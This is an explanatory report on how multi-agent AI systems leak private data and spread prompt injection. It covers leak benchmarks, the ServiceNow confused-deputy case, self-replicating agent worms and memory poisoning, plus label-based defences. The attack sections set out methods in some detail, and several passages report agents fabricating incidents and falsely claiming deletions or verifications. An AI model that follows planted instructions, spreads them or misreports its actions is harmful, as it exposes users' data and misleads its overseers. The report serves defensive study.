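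Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in ordinary office work. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in working copies of eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to email a hiring manager an update on the candidates. The files contain a note that one candidate has disclosed a criminal record, which the manager is not entitled to see. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included this information in the email.

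The researchers tested twelve agents built from eight models and four kinds of scaffolding software. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers they should have protected, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The agents seem to recognise data that is usually treated as secret, but miss information that is private only because of who is receiving it.

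These rates come from a stress test. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also reworded the requests to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a message that quoted its sources exactly, though no request asked for the protected information. The differences between kinds of data are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

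Models can also choose the right subject and still share too much about it. In *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office on behalf of a user whose life history it had in memory. It included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but in at least one of five attempts it also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts the office did not need. A model could easily leak Aster's layoffs in this way, because they seem to belong in any summary of the takeover.

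### Messages that the user never sees

A company that checks only what its agents tell users will miss many leaks. In the AgentLeak benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues gave each of five models 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive items, but the task required only three of them. Each model worked once as a single agent and once as a pair of agents, in which a coordinator delegated to a worker.

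In the half of the scenarios that had no attack, the agent pairs leaked something in 26.6% of their final answers, 46.4% of their memory records and 69.3% of their messages to each other. The figures for all scenarios together are almost the same. In 41.7% of all runs, a message or memory record leaked something even though the final answer did not.

In a smaller test of four popular software frameworks, without attacks, agents leaked in only 28–35% of their messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main test to attacks, but the attack-free half of that test also had the higher rate, so something else about the tasks or the set-up must account for the gap.

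In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents also put sensitive data into requests to outside tools, such as searches, 62–86% of the time, and into logs even more often. Most of the detected leaks were paraphrases, such as "account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact amount, so a filter that looks for number formats would not catch them.

The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may well do better. But the difference between messages and results persists in PiSAs, where GPT-5.6 Sol agents with a coordinator revealed 15.9% of the inappropriate facts in messages and 8.0% in the summary used for the decision.

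El Yagoubi and colleagues count a message as a leak if it contains anything the task did not require, even when both agents work for the same user. Many of these "leaks" reached nobody new and are better described as needless copies. Such copies still make a later disclosure more likely, because more agents, stores and logs hold the data.

This standard also helps explain why AgentLeak and PiSAs seem to disagree about the effect of adding agents. In AgentLeak, the share of runs with at least one leak rose from 43.2% with one agent to 68.9% with two, while in PiSAs, splitting the work among several agents reduced leaks. AgentLeak's single agent had no other agent to message, so only its final answer could be checked for leaks. In PiSAs, each agent began with one person's information, so splitting the work also split the data. Aster's finance and support agents would presumably gain the same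 protection only while their data stayed separate, which the shared memory store prevents.

### Leaks add up with use

An agent that seems discreet in one test may overshare over months of work. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models the stored profiles of ten fictional users, averaging 147 facts each. The models then wrote messages for about 45 purposes per user, such as applying for a bank loan. The same fact could be necessary for one message and inappropriate in another.

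GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts about a user somewhere they did not belong after one task, and 9.6% after forty. When the model attempted each task five times, the share rose to 25.1%, because it leaked different facts in response to identical requests.

This measure can only go up, since a fact that has leaked once stays on the count, so the increase reflects accumulated risk and does not mean that the model became more careless. If each message has an independent chance p of revealing a certain fact, the probability that at least one of n messages reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 2% risk per message becomes a 55% risk over forty messages. Counting this way suits a secret, because a landlord who has learned a tenant's diagnosis still knows it even if later letters don't mention it.

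Guo and colleagues saw the same effect of repetition with newer models. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one run and on 46.0% in at least one of five runs. Across the twelve agents, repetition raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. A company that runs each test only once before deploying an agent will therefore underestimate what the agent can leak.

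Leak rates also depend on the scaffolding. In a single run in OpenClaw, a different framework, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks, so a model's privacy score does not necessarily apply to every product built on it.

### Why the rates do not compare

It is tempting to line these percentages up and conclude that one system is safer than another. But they measure different things.

| Benchmark | What the main percentage measures | Runs | What counts as a leak |
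|---|---|---|---|
| PiSAs, by Gupta and colleagues | Share of inappropriate facts | Any of three | The fact appears in an agent's message or in the summary for the decision |
| AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues | Share of runs with at least one leak | One | An item that the task did not require appears in an answer, message or memory |
| CIMemories, by Mireshghallah and colleagues | Share of a user's facts | Any of five, over all tasks | The fact appears in a message to someone who should not receive it |
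| AgentCIScope, by Guo and colleagues | Share of tasks with at least one leak | One, or any of five | A protected fact reaches a prohibited outside recipient |

Suppose an agent at Aster has to keep twenty facts private during a task and reveals one of them. Its leak rate is 5% if we count the share of facts revealed, but 100% if we count the share of tasks with at least one leak.

The choice of scenarios can matter even more. Gupta and colleagues adapted part of another benchmark, AgentSocialBench, to run with the same agents and scoring as one of their own tasks, a task about assigning work to software engineers. With no privacy instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared 13% of the facts they should have withheld in the AgentSocialBench scenarios and 88% in the researchers' own.

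Some benchmarks cannot detect leaks between users. CI-Work (2026) tests a single agent that retrieves documents for business tasks, and it distinguishes the content each task needs from sensitive content the task does not need. As Gupta and colleagues point out, it has no second user and no information that builds up over time. An agent could score perfectly on it and still save one user's secret where another user's agent will read it.

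### What discretion costs

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to protect privacy. Another is to filter each message before the agent sends it. PrivacyChecker, a filter from 2025, has a language model list the information flows in the agent's context and describe each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. The model then judges whether each flow is appropriate, and the filter removes or rewrites any that are not.

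Gupta and colleagues tested both remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol on samples from all nine of their tasks. Each cell below gives the share of inappropriate facts that leaked, followed by the share of required facts the agents gathered.

| | No privacy instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | 20.0% / 92.2% | 6.5% / 81.4% |
| One shared agent, with PrivacyChecker | 16.1% / 92.8% | 6.2% / 77.9% |
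| Coordinator | 45.6% / 87.5% | 17.6% / 55.4% |
| Coordinator, with PrivacyChecker | 36.7% / 79.5% | 13.2% / 51.4% |
| Peer-to-peer | 31.8% / 67.7% | 10.3% / 50.1% |
| Peer-to-peer, with PrivacyChecker | 24.0% / 67.2% | 8.4% / 45.1% |

The strict instruction cut leaks by more than half in every arrangement, but agents with a coordinator then gathered barely half of the information they needed. PrivacyChecker reduced leaks less and usually lowered completeness by a few more points.

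The PrivacyChecker filter appears to add very little for a single agent that already has the strict instruction. The paper reports that the filter reduced the single agent's leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, but the 24.8% comes from the larger main test. In the smaller sample, the same model leaked 6.5% with the strict instruction alone.

Privacy instructions helped the older models less. In an attack-free test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a privacy prompt lowered leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but it lowered leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models given such prompts tended to overgeneralise and share either everything or nothing.

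Gupta and colleagues tested Privasis, a small separate model trained to remove private details from text. It brought the single agent's leaks down to 5.9%, but the agent then made the correct decision only 43.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% when PrivacyChecker did the filtering.

Training the agent's own model has produced less encouraging results so far. Gupta and colleagues tested the model from *PrivacyAlign*, which learned from people's judgments. As a single agent, it leaked 76.2% of the inappropriate facts. With a coordinator, it leaked only 1.3%, but this was because the agents told each other almost nothing, and they gathered just 2.4% of the facts they needed. The model's small size, four billion parameters, may be the reason, and the result is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a larger model.

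Software can do much better if someone tells it which sensitive items may be shared. El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor that masked every sensitive item not on the approved list for the task and channel. Leaks in messages and memory fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell only from 78.6% to 73.9%. A company that wanted this result would have to write such a list for every task.

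Agents can sometimes leak less without completing less work, though. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave a single agent a safe version of each sensitive fact. For example, a note about a hospital appointment came with "Avi is unavailable from 10:00 to 11:00". Leaks fell from 18.0% to 4.9%, and correct decisions rose from 26.7% to 42.7%. A warning that the details were sensitive, without the safe version, barely reduced leaks. The agent's difficulty was working out what to say instead. Guo and colleagues likewise found no sign that agents must leak to be useful. The agent that leaked least completed 97.1% of its tasks, and the one that leaked most completed 99.0%.

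### How far to trust the labels

All these rates depend on someone correctly deciding what counts as inappropriate. Gupta and colleagues had three people with IT expertise judge 600 facts from the three IT tasks in their benchmark. The reviewers agreed with each other 95.8% of the time, and their majority verdict matched the benchmark's label 86.5% of the time. In 80 of the 81 mismatches, the majority accepted a fact that the benchmark labels inappropriate.

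The benchmark is therefore stricter than these reviewers. Most of the disputed facts were private details attached to something useful or weak evidence for a decision, similar to the kinds that agents leaked most. The headline rates probably overstate how much ordinary colleagues would object to, but nobody has calculated by how much. The visibility labels matched the reviewers' views less well, at 80.6%.

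Guo and colleagues checked 157 protected facts and found 94.3% agreement with a human annotator. In one disagreement, the annotator thought it was fine to tell hotel staff some of a guest's personal preferences, because the staff could then offer better service. Personal preferences were among the facts that agents leaked most often, so some of the leaks the study counted may have been acceptable.

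Mireshghallah and colleagues avoided many disputes by dropping every case where their three simulated privacy attitudes led to different judgements, so their results cover only clear violations. However, GPT-5 produced the labels and was also one of the models tested, which could have worked in its favour.

Models also do most of the scoring because there are too many messages for the researchers to read. This seems to be a smaller problem than the labels. The scoring models in PiSAs agreed with people on 88.7% of decisions, and a human expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks sampled from AgentLeak.

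The invented scenarios could make oversharing look more or less common than it is, and it is harder to tell which. In PiSAs, each person's secrets sit in a short note next to the facts that the task requires, which may make an agent more likely to share them than if they were in a real mailbox. But real agents run for months and encounter the same secrets many times, so they may have more chances to share them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real information arrives through emails, chats and meetings, and that they did not test whether facts from one task turn up in a later one.

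In all four benchmarks, the rules also stay the same throughout a task. Separate tests of this kind could show whether Aster's support agent withholds the $40 price on 10 March and whether it gives the price freely on 17 March. They would not show whether an agent that saved the price as a secret notices that Aster has since announced it, or whether an agent with notes on the legal memo stops using them after the lawyers restrict the memo.

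## Prompt injection that spreads from one agent to another

The agents in those benchmarks leaked information because they were trying to be useful. An attacker can cause worse leaks by prompt injection. When several agents work together, the attack can spread beyond the agent that first reads the hostile text, because that agent may turn the text into a request to another agent, which may have access to more data or more powerful tools.

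### How a request loses its origin

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a human user, posted in forums, sent each other messages and traded goods. In one test, an agent held details of its user's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The attacker sent a single message to a second agent and never contacted the first. The attacker presented the job as helping a newcomer settle in and reporting back.

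The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the message. Over five messages, the first agent disclosed all four details, and the second agent passed them to the attacker. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker, and the second agent's user did not know that the agent was taking part.

The system lost track of the message's origin in two steps. First, the attacker's message entered the second agent's context alongside its legitimate instructions. A model can't reliably keep the two apart because, as *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out, everything in the context can influence what the model writes, whoever wrote it. Second, the agent wrote a new message in its own words, and the platform correctly recorded that agent as the sender.

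Stricter identity checks would not have helped, because the second agent did write the questionnaire. A filter searching for the attacker's wording would have found none of it. Microsoft Research concludes that an agent has no built-in way to distinguish helping a colleague from relaying an attack, and that only someone who can trace messages across the whole network can see the pattern. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no one who can do this.

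The same thing could happen at Aster. Suppose that on 10 March the procurement agent reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden request for news of major purchases. The agent asks the finance agent whether any large deals will affect this year's orders, which is a sensible question for a procurement agent. The finance agent mentions Birch, and the procurement agent includes the answer in its next email to the supplier. Verifying the sender would not have prevented the leak, because the question did come from the procurement agent.

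An attacker can also make one source look like several. Microsoft's testers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. The accounts contacted agents about the same invented audit and named each other as people who could confirm it. One agent received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with summaries of its private conversations with five others. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. According to the report, "many" agents complied and some refused, but it gives no rate.

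In another test, the attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented incidents to support the accusation, and these would have looked like corroboration to any agent reading the thread.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user with no access to those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

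Every access check in this story is correct, since the compiler did have permission to write there. The mistake was using a permission the company had granted for one purpose to carry out someone else's request. To avoid this, a program has to track whose authority is behind each request.

This is much harder for agents than for compilers. Hardy's compiler took only a file name from the user, whereas an agent may take its whole plan from the text it reads. When agents delegate to each other, a request can also gain power, because each agent acts on it with its own tools and permissions.

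### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and Now Assist is its set of AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how someone with very limited access could use these agents to read restricted records. Aaron Costello, a researcher there, created an account that could open help-desk tickets but not read other people's, then put hostile text in the description of a new ticket.

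An administrator then used an agent that sorts tickets, which read the description. This agent had no tool for editing records, so the system found another that could read, create and update them. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

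The two agents had different tools but the same permissions, so the first agent was not recruiting a more privileged one. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The person who wrote the ticket therefore gained the administrator's access through the first agent and the ability to edit records through the second. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

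The recruitment relied on default settings. The language models available for Now Assist supported "agent discovery", which lets agents find others that can help with a task. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and could discover one another. A company could therefore connect its ticket sorter to its record editor without anyone deciding to, much as Aster connected its finance and support agents by giving them a shared memory store.

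ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello didn't dispute this. The Hacker News quoted him as saying that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's position is fair in that customers can change all the relevant settings, but they are unlikely to change settings they have never noticed. AppOmni says that even many administrators do not know about the components that find and coordinate agents. A safer default would require someone to connect two agents deliberately.

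AppOmni recommends several ways to limit the risk:

- Run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person approves each action.
- Leave off the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. It is off by default.
- Put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
- Monitor agents for actions that do not fit the original task.

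AppOmni sells a product that does the monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the last recommendation. Putting agents in separate teams seems the most dependable measure, because it keeps the powerful tool out of the first agent's reach even when that agent follows the hostile text, but it does not prevent an attack that uses only the tools within one team. Supervision works only if a person notices that copying text between two tickets has nothing to do with sorting them, which may be difficult for someone who approves a hundred actions a day.

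### Attacks that copy themselves

The ServiceNow attack ended once it reached its target. A worm, by contrast, is a program that keeps copying itself from one computer to the next. A worm for AI agents is text that the agents themselves copy and pass on.

Two demonstrations from 2024 established that prompt injection can spread from one agent to another. In Morris II, an email assistant that retrieved an email containing a self-replicating prompt could copy the prompt into the mail it sent. The infection lasted only as long as the assistant kept retrieving that email, and Zhang and colleagues describe the test systems as simplified. Prompt Infection showed hostile prompts spreading between cooperating agents.

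By 2026, researchers were testing worms on agents that had memories, contacts and money. On Microsoft's platform, a single message to one agent reached all six in a test group. Each agent sent private data from its user's wallet to the attacker, chose another agent from the directory and forwarded the instructions. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents ran out of permitted actions. The worm used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' users. Six agents are too few to estimate how far such a worm would spread, but this one needed no help from the attacker after the first message.

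Zhang and colleagues measured a worm's spread more systematically on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent loads a set of instruction files at the start of every session, and by default it can edit them. The worm gets an agent to write hostile instructions into one of these files. The agent then follows them at the start of each session and passes them to other agents it communicates with.

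The researchers tried three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action on five models, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the worm on. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials.

| Model | Saved the instructions | Carried out the action | Passed the worm on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
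|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The last two columns differ because an infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target. Repeated attempts raised the success rate against every model, but by different amounts. If GLM-5's responses to each attempt had been independent, with a 48% success rate per attempt, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded about 86% of the time. The actual rate was 56%, so GLM-5 usually kept refusing in situations where it had refused once.

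Kimi-K2.5 often saved the hostile instructions but later declined to run the harmful command, which protected its own computer. In about 15% of trials, it passed the worm on to its contacts without carrying out the action itself. A company that looked only for harmful commands would not notice that such an agent was infecting others.

Infection also succeeded more often through a "skill", an add-on package from a public marketplace (82% of the time), than through direct messages (55%) or web pages (51%). GLM-5 resisted most direct messages and web pages but accepted the skill in 90% of trials. Models may have accepted skills more often because agents routinely install packages and follow their setup steps.

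None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these rates may not apply to agents built on those companies' models. In an earlier test of a simulated market, Microsoft Research found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injections that worked on smaller models, but GPT-5 struggled when the researchers moved to networks of agents. It is hard to tell how much of this difference the network caused, because the model and the attacks also changed.

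### How far a worm travels

Restating a message hides its origin, but it can also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is a transfer from one agent to the next. Worms that spread through skills travelled 4.8 hops on average, and those that used a web page travelled 4.1, because each agent passed on a link or package whose contents stayed the same. Worms that spread by direct message travelled only 3.0 hops because each agent had to rewrite the instructions, and after several rewrites an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer.

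This offers some protection, but it isn't reliable. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used language models to search for hostile text that still works after other models summarise or paraphrase it. They report a worm that travelled three hops across different agent frameworks without anyone adapting it to each.

Zhang and colleagues used a model from epidemiology to estimate how an outbreak might spread. If an infected agent meets k others in each cycle of interaction, and the worm succeeds with probability s, the agent initially infects k × s others on average. The outbreak grows at first if this average is above one. With five contacts, the average is 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5.

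The model also allows for repairs. If people clean a fraction γ of the infected agents in each cycle, and cleaned agents can catch the worm again, the infected share eventually settles at:

```
1 − [ −ln(1 − γ) ] / ln(1 + k × s)
```

With γ at 5%, about 95% of agents would be infected at any given time even if they all ran on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models. Cleaning half of the infected agents every cycle would still leave between 37% and 58% of all agents infected, depending on the model.

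These projections are closer to a worst case than a forecast. They assume that all agents use the same model and mix evenly. The value of s also comes from tests that allowed an infected agent up to three attempts on a single target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. An infected agent would have to make the same effort with five targets per cycle, and limits on the number of actions, like those that stopped Microsoft's worm, could prevent this. The calculation better supports the conclusion that cleaning agents one by one will not end an outbreak while they remain easy to reinfect.

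Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the system, stopped the worm completely. But none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. They also report similar infection rates on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, so the weakness is not unique to OpenClaw.

Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many hops a message can travel, quarantining suspicious messages, and recording what each agent tells the others. It also recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. Such training would be difficult to apply strictly, because delegation requires one agent to act on another's message. If Aster's procurement agent never acted on such messages, the finance agent could not get an order history from it. A more workable rule would depend on where the request in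 the message came from, which integrity labels are meant to record.

### Instructions that wait in memory

Hostile text that an agent saves to memory may do nothing until a session weeks later. This kind of attack is called memory poisoning. Zha and Wang describe it as a sequence in time, where the symbol ≺ means "happens before":

```
tainted write ≺ exposed read ≺ high-risk action
```

A tainted write stores text that an attacker has influenced. An exposed read puts that text into a model's context, and the high-risk action is whatever the model then does with its tools. Each step may look harmless on its own, because agents routinely save notes and read them back, and the agent has permission to perform the final action.

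Zha and Wang argue that reading is a threat to integrity in agent systems. Traditional security treats writing as the main way to corrupt a system and reading as a danger mostly to confidentiality. A malicious file on an ordinary disk does nothing until a program runs it, but reading it may change what an agent does next.

Zha and Wang analysed the source code of three agent frameworks, which they do not name because the developers are still fixing the problems. They found 31 places where an agent could save text that it would later load into its context. In 26 of them, the text appeared in the user's turn, and in the other five it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the owner. Agents followed hostile text more often when it appeared in the user's turn. Zha and Wang attribute this to models treating such text as a direct command and the system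 prompt more as background. They describe the rates only as "high" for the user's turn and "lower" for the system prompt.

Lists of pending tasks were the most useful places for an attacker to plant instructions, because some agents check them on a timer. An agent that checks its list every half hour will read a poisoned entry even if no one sends it another message.

Poisoned text can also survive restarts. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the hostile instructions were still in the file every time. The agents acted on them after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection.

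At Aster, the procurement agent might read a hostile web page on 5 March and save what looks like a note about a supplier's reporting requirements. On 12 March, the finance agent might read that note in the shared store while preparing a payment, and tell the supplier about the takeover. Anyone investigating the second session would see a company agent following a note saved by another company agent. Blocking the web page at that point would not remove the note or any memories that agents had since based on it, and cancelling those is a separate problem.

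Zha and Wang propose software that interrupts the sequence. It prevents tainted text from returning to a context in which the agent can take risky actions. It also locks the instruction files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and reduces what an agent can do after it has read something from outside. They prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the software enforces these rules and keeps track of which text is tainted. The proof's usefulness therefore depends on whether the software can still track tainted text after a model rewrites it.

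### Agents in a live setting

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, persistent memory, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The study was exploratory, so it can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are. Attacks designed by researchers also don't show how often agents fail when many people use them in unplanned ways.

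Agents in the study reported deleting confidential data that was still accessible. Microsoft's testers saw an agent report that it had completed a verification process, but the system's logs showed no record of it. If Aster discovered that its procurement agent had been manipulated, it would need logs that the agent did not write, because it could not rely on the agent's account of what it had read, sent or deleted.

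Agents can also influence each other for the better. On Microsoft's platform, a few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages, and one wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the statement when they refused attacks that had worked before. But the warnings spread the same way the false accusation had, through agents believing what other agents posted, so a popular post could presumably also make agents less careful.

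### Pressure from other agents

An agent may also do something harmful because of what its peers do or offer, without any hidden instruction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI agents in which some reasoned that they should continue because others had already begun, although it is unclear how much this influenced them.

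Defences that look for injected instructions are poorly suited to this kind of pressure. For example, a supplier's agent could offer Aster's procurement agent faster delivery in return for next year's purchasing plans. This would be an ordinary commercial offer from a known sender, but the procurement agent would still need to know that it isn't allowed to accept.

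## Labels that follow data through an agent system

Zha and Wang's defence against worms depends on software recognising tainted text after a model has rewritten it. Information-flow control, which is much older than language models, can do this. Software attaches a label to every piece of data, gives anything made from that data a label at least as strict, and checks the label before the agent sends or changes anything. A reference monitor, which is trusted code outside the model, checks every flow, and the model cannot bypass it. The monitor only compares labels, so an attacker can't get past it by wording a message cleverly.

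### Secrecy, integrity and lattices

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published their rules for secrecy in 1973. In their model, documents and users have levels such as "confidential" and "secret". A program may read only what its user's level allows, and it may not copy what it has read to a place with a lower level. The ban on copying downwards is needed even when users have clearance to handle secrets, because someone may have tampered with the program they are running. An agent that has read a hostile email is in a similar position to that program.

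Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity. Under Biba's rules, data from an unreliable source must not influence anything that requires a reliable one. Dorothy Denning had shown in 1976 that labels can form a lattice rather than a single scale from low to high. In a lattice, two labels can be neither stricter nor looser than each other, as with finance-only and legal-only documents. Any two labels in a lattice must have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

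Researchers write ⊑ for "may flow to" and ⊔ for the join. Kim and colleagues give each item two labels, one for its permitted readers and one for whether it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The rules are:

```
Readers:     R₁ ⊑ R₂   when R₁ includes everyone in R₂
             R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂
Integrity:   T ⊑ U
             T ⊔ U = U
```

Information may move to a place with the same readers or a subset of them. Only people who may read all of the sources may read something made from them, so its permitted readers are the intersection (∩) of the sources' reader sets, meaning the members those sets share. If any source is untrusted, the result is also untrusted.

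Suppose Aster's finance agent summarises a staff calendar and a memo about paying for Birch, then adds a web page about Birch's share price.

| Item | Readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | Finance, legal | Trusted |
| Calendar | Finance, legal, support | Trusted |
| Summary of the memo and calendar | Finance, legal | Trusted |
| Web page | Everyone | Untrusted |
| Summary of all three | Finance, legal | Untrusted |

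Support staff may read the calendar but not the memo, so they may not read either summary. Everyone may read the web page, so it doesn't change who can read the summary, but it does change the summary's integrity. The finance agent can still show the summary to a lawyer, but it should not move money based on it.

A plain set of readers does not record who imposed each restriction. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov addressed this in 1997 with labels that name owners, each of whom lists permitted readers. A summary of Aster's deal and its layoffs might have this label:

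```
{ finance: finance, legal;   personnel: personnel, finance, legal }
```

Only someone on every owner's list may read the summary, which leaves finance and legal. Each owner may loosen only its own list. When Aster announces the deal, finance can open its list to everyone, but the summary is still limited to personnel, finance and legal because of the layoffs.

### Secrets that affect an action without appearing in it

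Suppose the procurement agent emails a supplier "please hold all orders" only if the takeover is going ahead. The email does not mention the takeover, but a supplier who knows this rule learns of it from the email. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) handles it by giving every step inside an "if" the label of the condition. The email then has the same permitted readers as the information about the takeover, and the supplier is not one of them.

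Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the underlying goal a precise form in 1982. They called it noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. Let f(p, s) be everything an outsider can observe when a program runs on public input p and secret input s. Noninterference requires:

```
f(p, s) = f(p, s′)   for all p, s and s′
```

A tester could look for a violation in Aster's support agent by asking it the same question twice, once with a takeover price of $40 in its memory and once with $45. Models choose their words partly at random, so the tester must compare how likely each reply is in the two cases. If the likelihoods differ for any question, the price interferes with the agent's public output. The matching requirement for integrity is that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted actions.

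### Why labels keep tightening

Unlike the code of an ordinary program, a language model does not show which values go into each result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that software can currently only assume that a model's output depends on everything the model has read. Every item therefore ends up with all the labels, which the paper calls "label explosion".

Suppose the finance agent starts the day with a public price list and can write to anyone. After it reads the memo about Birch, it can write only to finance and legal. After it opens a report that only finance may read, it can no longer write to legal. Once it reads a supplier's web page, it also cannot place an order, even one unrelated to the memo, the report or the page. A new session would give it an empty context, but any notes it retrieved from memory would bring their labels with them.

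In November 2026, Kim and colleagues measured how much labelling can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. They ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. One version of the agent labelled all output from commands and files as untrusted and confidential, and nobody was available to approve exceptions. It completed 35.3% of the office tasks and 21.3% of the command-line tasks, compared with 94.1% and 77.9% for an agent with no restrictions.

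Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIF* that noninterference is too strong a goal for language models, because any word may affect any later one, at least weakly. Researchers have therefore tried to limit what the model reads or to find out which inputs really mattered.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An agent can often handle a text without its main model reading it. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a design in which a planning model can use tools and a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. The software stores the untrusted text in variables, and the planning model receives only the variable names.

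CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, implements this design as a program. Suppose a buyer asks Aster's procurement agent to find a delivery date on a supplier's page and email it to a colleague. The planning model writes code that fetches the page, has the quarantined model extract the date, and emails the date to the colleague. If the page contains an instruction to email the takeover price to the supplier, the planning model never reads it, and the quarantined model cannot send email.

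The page can still supply a false date or, if the task were a payment, an attacker's bank account. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks each tool's policy before running the tool.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. They used the 21 workplace messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that also plants attacks in the data agents read. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the tasks without its policies, but only 4 to 6 with them. The models resisted all 105 attacks in every setting, with or without policies, so the test could not show how much protection the policies added.

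A harsher test on the same tasks does show the protection. Zhou and colleagues built a system called ELBA, in which agents write programs in Haskell and an existing library tracks the labels. To make the attacks succeed against the model, the researchers replaced a sub-agent's whole task with the attacker's text whenever the sub-agent received that text. ELBA stopped all 735 attacks with policies, compared with 425–621 without them, depending on the model. With policies, the number of tasks it completed under attack fell from 494–558 to 294–351.

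CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before the software reads anything, which rules out requests such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email". FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more flexible. Its planning model can open a variable and read the text, but the context then takes on the text's label, and the monitor restricts what the agent does next.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) compares FIDES with other agents on AgentDojo. It also tests Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can account for them in its plans. The table gives the results with o3-mini.

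| Agent | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies made labels look worse by comparing them with agents that had no restrictions. In practice, companies often require a person to approve consequential actions, so it is fairer to measure how many approvals labels avoid. FIDES needed an average of 18.8 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while the agent without labels needed 48.2.

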